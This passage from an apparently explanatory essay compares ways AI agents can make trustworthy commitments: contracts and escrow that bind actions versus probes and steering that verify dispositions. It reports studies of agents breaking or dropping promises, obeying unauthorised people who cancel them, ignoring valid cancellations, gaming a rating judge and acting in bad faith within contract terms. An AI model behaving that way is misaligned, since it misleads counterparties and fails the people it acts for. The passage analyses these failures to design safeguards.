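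The parties can let an agreed judge settle some of these questions, like the model that rates the hotels, but a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating. The paper also suggests having other agents look for loopholes before anyone signs. This should help, though the paper cites work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield for the view that no contract covers everything its parties care about.

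A verified disposition could add the most here. An agent that cares about the family's interests would avoid booking three towns without needing a clause against it. A contract also reduces how accurate the verification must be, because it limits what a bad agent can gain. Suppose escrow prevents a theft of 100 and leaves only small dodges, such as taking a commission, whose payoffs are close to the standard ones. The highest tolerable miss rate then rises from about 2% to almost half, and the best probes for lies have miss rates well below that. But nobody has shown that a probe can detect low effort or bad faith as well as it detects lies.

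Steering also seems better suited to this kind of gap than to a single large promise. It has mostly changed average behaviour, and an occasional lapse matters less when the contract has already ruled out the worst outcomes.

### Willing but unable

Good intentions don't help if the agent can't do what it has promised. Tang and colleagues distinguish three reasons an agent may be unable to keep a promise: it has no suitable tool, it won't be running at the right time, or someone else has to act and the agent can't commit them. Any of these could prevent the seller's agent from keeping its promise that a courier will come tonight.

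Giving an agent the right tool helps, but it doesn't ensure that the agent uses it. The four small models that failed in 45.9% of responses without tools failed in 14.8% when they had a scheduler. They still didn't call the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. Telling the models what they could do between messages reduced failures to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had the scheduler.

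Tang and colleagues also had a checker flag bad replies so that the model could rewrite them. This removed more failures, but it did so by having the model say honestly what would not happen. For the bicycle, a better solution is for the seller's agent to book the courier at once and show the buyer the booking. The buyer can then check the booking without asking what the agent intends to do later.

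An agent also has to know whether it still owes what it promised. In the workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, only the promise's recipient, anyone the recipient had named, and anyone the operator's policy authorised could validly cancel it.

The models often obeyed anyone who cancelled a promise, and they also often ignored valid cancellations. Without a stated policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of cases when an unauthorised colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69% of cases after a valid cancellation, sometimes a few messages after acknowledging the cancellation.

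A cooperative disposition might not fix either error, because the models that make them seem to be trying to help. Keeping a written record of promises stopped the second error in four of the five models tested. Adding such a record to a policy on who may cancel raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 49% to 83%.

By the same rule, the seller can't release its agent from a promise made to the buyer, but an agent used to obeying its owner might drop the promise anyway. Under a contract like the travel agreement, nobody can talk the agent out of its obligations, because the deal ends only in the ways the terms allow. For the same reason, the sick family can't cancel.

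### What each approach requires

| | Binding the action | Verifying the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| **What the parties must specify** | The terms and a model of what each tool can do | The trait, how to set or measure it, and an acceptable error rate |
| **What they must trust** | The enforcer, its software, and its information about the world | The test results, the proof of which agent ran, and the owner's willingness to let it act |
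| **What they must reveal** | The terms and a record of the agent's actions | The agent's settings and test results, at least to an auditor |

Binding actions requires more work for each new kind of deal, although *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes reusable modules for common tasks such as payments and bookings. A disposition could in principle carry over to deals nobody described in advance, but so far steering vectors have transferred unreliably even between simple games.

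Neither approach keeps everything private. An owner who binds only the agent's actions can keep its weights, prompt and steering secret, but the terms may reveal something. The travel agency, for example, learns from the family's contract that it may spend up to €2,000. An agent acting in bad faith could spend nearly all of it without breaking any term.
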